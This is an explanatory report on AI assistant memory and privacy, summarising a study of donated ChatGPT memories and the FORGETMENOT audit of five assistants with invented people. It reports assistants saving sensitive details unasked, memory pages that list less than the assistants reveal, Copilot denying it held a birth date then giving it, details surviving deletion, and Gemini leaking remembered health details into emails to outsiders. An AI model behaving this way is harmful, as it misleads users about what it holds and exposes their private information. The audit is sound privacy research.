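Controls that need only one click can also disappoint users, and someone who sees little change after pressing a button has good reason not to press it again. In 2022 Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's buttons using data donated by more than 20,000 volunteers. They compared the videos people saw after using a working button with those people saw when the button did nothing. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

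### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

An AI assistant's memory raises the question of who writes the profile. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had exported and donated. Data collection ended in February 2026. The dataset contained 179,057 conversations, along with 7,051 saved memories from 766 of these people.

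Software searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for spelling mistakes. It found one before 4.64% of the memories, or about 327. ChatGPT had written the other 95.36% without an explicit request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reported 96% for a different collection.

The method probably misses some requests. If Mara writes "from now on, give me recipes without meat", she clearly wants ChatGPT to remember it, but she uses none of the usual words. Even a perfect count would show only that people had not asked for an entry, not that they would object to it. Many would be glad that ChatGPT remembered they were vegetarian.

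Zaman and Hoque see a contradiction between this result and OpenAI's help page on memory. At the time, the page told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" and explained that they could teach it something by telling it. But a version Zaman and Hoque reproduce also warned that ChatGPT might save details without being asked, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice to users who read that part of the page. When the researchers tried the feature, the "memory updated" notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something.

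The help page also said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. To measure how much health information the memories contained, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3, label each one and give it a risk score from 1 to 5. The model labelled 2,899 memories, or 41%, as health disclosures. This figure is too high, because the model also gave 5,760 memories a score of 1, meaning they contained no personal health data. That leaves 1,291, or 18%. Most of the memories labelled as health disclosures were ages, jobs and similar details that the model classed as relevant to health.

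The instructions also told the model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. If Mara asked about multiple sclerosis without mentioning her brother, the model would record her as disclosing her own condition.

Even so, 96 memories received the highest score, reserved for patient numbers and stigmatised conditions such as HIV or addiction. Users may have asked ChatGPT to save a few of these, but probably not all, so OpenAI's training does not seem to have kept out every sensitive detail.

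Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnoses. They give examples, such as a memory that the user has a persistent dry cough, but their totals do not show a general tendency. The two highest risk levels made up 3.6% of both conversations and memories. Symptoms accounted for 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memories.

This study is now hard to repeat because, by September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the list of saved memories with a "Memory Summary", which does not show separate entries unless the user switches back to the old system. As far as the researchers could tell, the file users can export no longer contains them either.

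### Testing assistants with invented people

To check whether a memory page is complete, an outsider needs to know what the assistant has been told. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, therefore invented two people, each with 83 personal details, from a date of birth and a passport number to medical conditions and family quarrels. They chose unusual values so that an assistant could not easily guess them.

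A language model then wrote conversations in which these details came up during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email. In June and July 2026 a program typed the conversations into free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. The whole audit took about 3,800 sessions.

The researchers checked what each assistant had kept by reading its memory page, if it had one, and by asking "What do you remember about me?" and then about each detail by name. They also tried to get details out indirectly, with tasks that needed them or with urgent demands. Another language model, GPT-4.1, compared each answer with the true value, and it agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 answers. Checking an answer against a known value is much easier than judging whether a memory poses a health risk, so this judge deserves more trust than the one in the ChatGPT study.

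Researchers can show that a service has kept something by entering details about invented people. If an assistant mentions a rare illness in a new conversation, and nobody but the researchers ever typed it into that account, the service must have stored it somewhere. This method can't reliably show that a service has not kept something, because the assistant may refuse to answer or fail to find the detail. In one test, Copilot said it did not have the user's birth date and then gave it in reply to an indirect request.

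They also can't show how common a problem is among real customers. Few people tell an assistant 83 personal facts in about 13 conversations, and the audit used only two people and no paid accounts.

The table gives the results for ordinary conversations, in which the invented person never asked the assistant to remember anything. Before testing, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, except in the last column, where they deleted both and waited 48 hours.

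| Assistant | Details on the memory page | Details found on the page or by asking | Direct questions that revealed the detail, memory kept | The same questions, after deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 80.7% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | about 59% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | none | 39.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | none | 33.7% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 31.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

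The "found" column has higher numbers than the two columns to its right because it counts any detail that turned up at least once, while the others count every attempt.

### What the memory page leaves out

On average, asking about each of the 83 details by name revealed 21.2 percentage points more of them (about 18 details) than the memory page showed. The gap was zero for Claude and 31.3 points for ChatGPT, which revealed 71.1% of the details when asked directly but listed 39.8% on its memory page. Gemini and Copilot listed none, so everything they revealed was part of the gap.

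The general question revealed little more than the page did and 19.0 points less than the specific ones, although the companies suggest questions of this kind in their documentation. Mara may have to ask about her brother's illness to find out whether ChatGPT has an entry about it. If so, she can't discover, correct or delete the entry unless she already suspects it exists.

Some of the gap may come from old chats rather than a hidden part of the memory. The researchers deleted the chats first to rule this out, but only the companies can confirm that the assistants had stopped using them.

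Jarin and colleagues also tested pasted texts that contain the word "remember". Suppose Mara pastes a note to herself, "remember to tell the doctor that my fingers go numb at night", and asks the assistant to shorten it. The assistant may take "remember" as an instruction to save the fact. With texts like this, the share of details that the researchers could find rose by 25.3 percentage points for Copilot and 15.7 for Claude. Claude had saved no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from the ordinary conversations, but it saved half of those in pasted text. The average gap between the memory page and direct questions grew to 25.5 points.

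### What survives deletion

Deleting everything reduced what the assistants revealed, but by very different amounts. Copilot answered almost as many direct questions after deletion as before. ChatGPT still produced details such as a history of ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from parents, which nobody would guess about a stranger. When the researchers combined all their question types and both kinds of conversation, every assistant revealed something:

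| Assistant | Average share of questions that revealed a detail after deletion |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |
| Replika | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

The smallest figures are harder to interpret because the judge was wrong in about 1% of the cases that humans checked, and a few details, such as sex or home country, are easy to guess however carefully the researchers chose the rest. These two effects could account for much of Claude's result in ordinary conversations (0.6% of direct questions), but not for ChatGPT's 26.7%. Testing a new account with no information about the invented person would show how much they contribute.

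The Gemini result has a different weakness, because the option to delete all memories was unavailable during the test and the researchers could delete only the chat history. What remained afterwards does not show that deleting all memories would have failed.

Companies can also reply that the test came too early because deletion takes time. OpenAI has said that deleted chats leave its systems within 30 days, so some of the details that ChatGPT revealed after 48 hours might have gone by the end of the month. But a customer who presses "delete" expects the assistant to stop using the information, and a delay in clearing storage does not explain why the assistant can still read it. A customer who invokes the legal right to erasure has no better way to check the result than these researchers had.

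Other companies promise less. According to Jarin and colleagues, Replika's policy makes users responsible for not sharing personal information, and the privacy policies of several assistants do not make clear how long the assistants keep memories.

### When an assistant sends what it remembers

A memory page and a delete button let people control what the service stores, but not how the assistant uses it. Jarin and colleagues connected Gemini to an email account and had it write to an outside recipient. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the sent email but not in the current conversation, so it could only have come from memory. Gemini leaked the detail in 31.9% of these tests. Of the 83 details, 59 leaked in at least one test, including a home address, a surgery after a miscarriage and heavy drinking.

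In terms of contextual integrity, the information had moved from a private conversation to a stranger's inbox. Gemini protected identifiers such as passport numbers fairly well, leaking only about 10% of them. It disclosed health and family history much more often, since these have no fixed format for a filter to look for.

The researchers designed the requests to draw on particular details, and the accounts had received pasted texts full of the word "remember", so the 31.9% is not an estimate of how many everyday emails would leak something. The test shows that such a leak is possible with a product that anyone can use. It can't be used to compare companies, because the other four assistants did not send emails on their own during the study.
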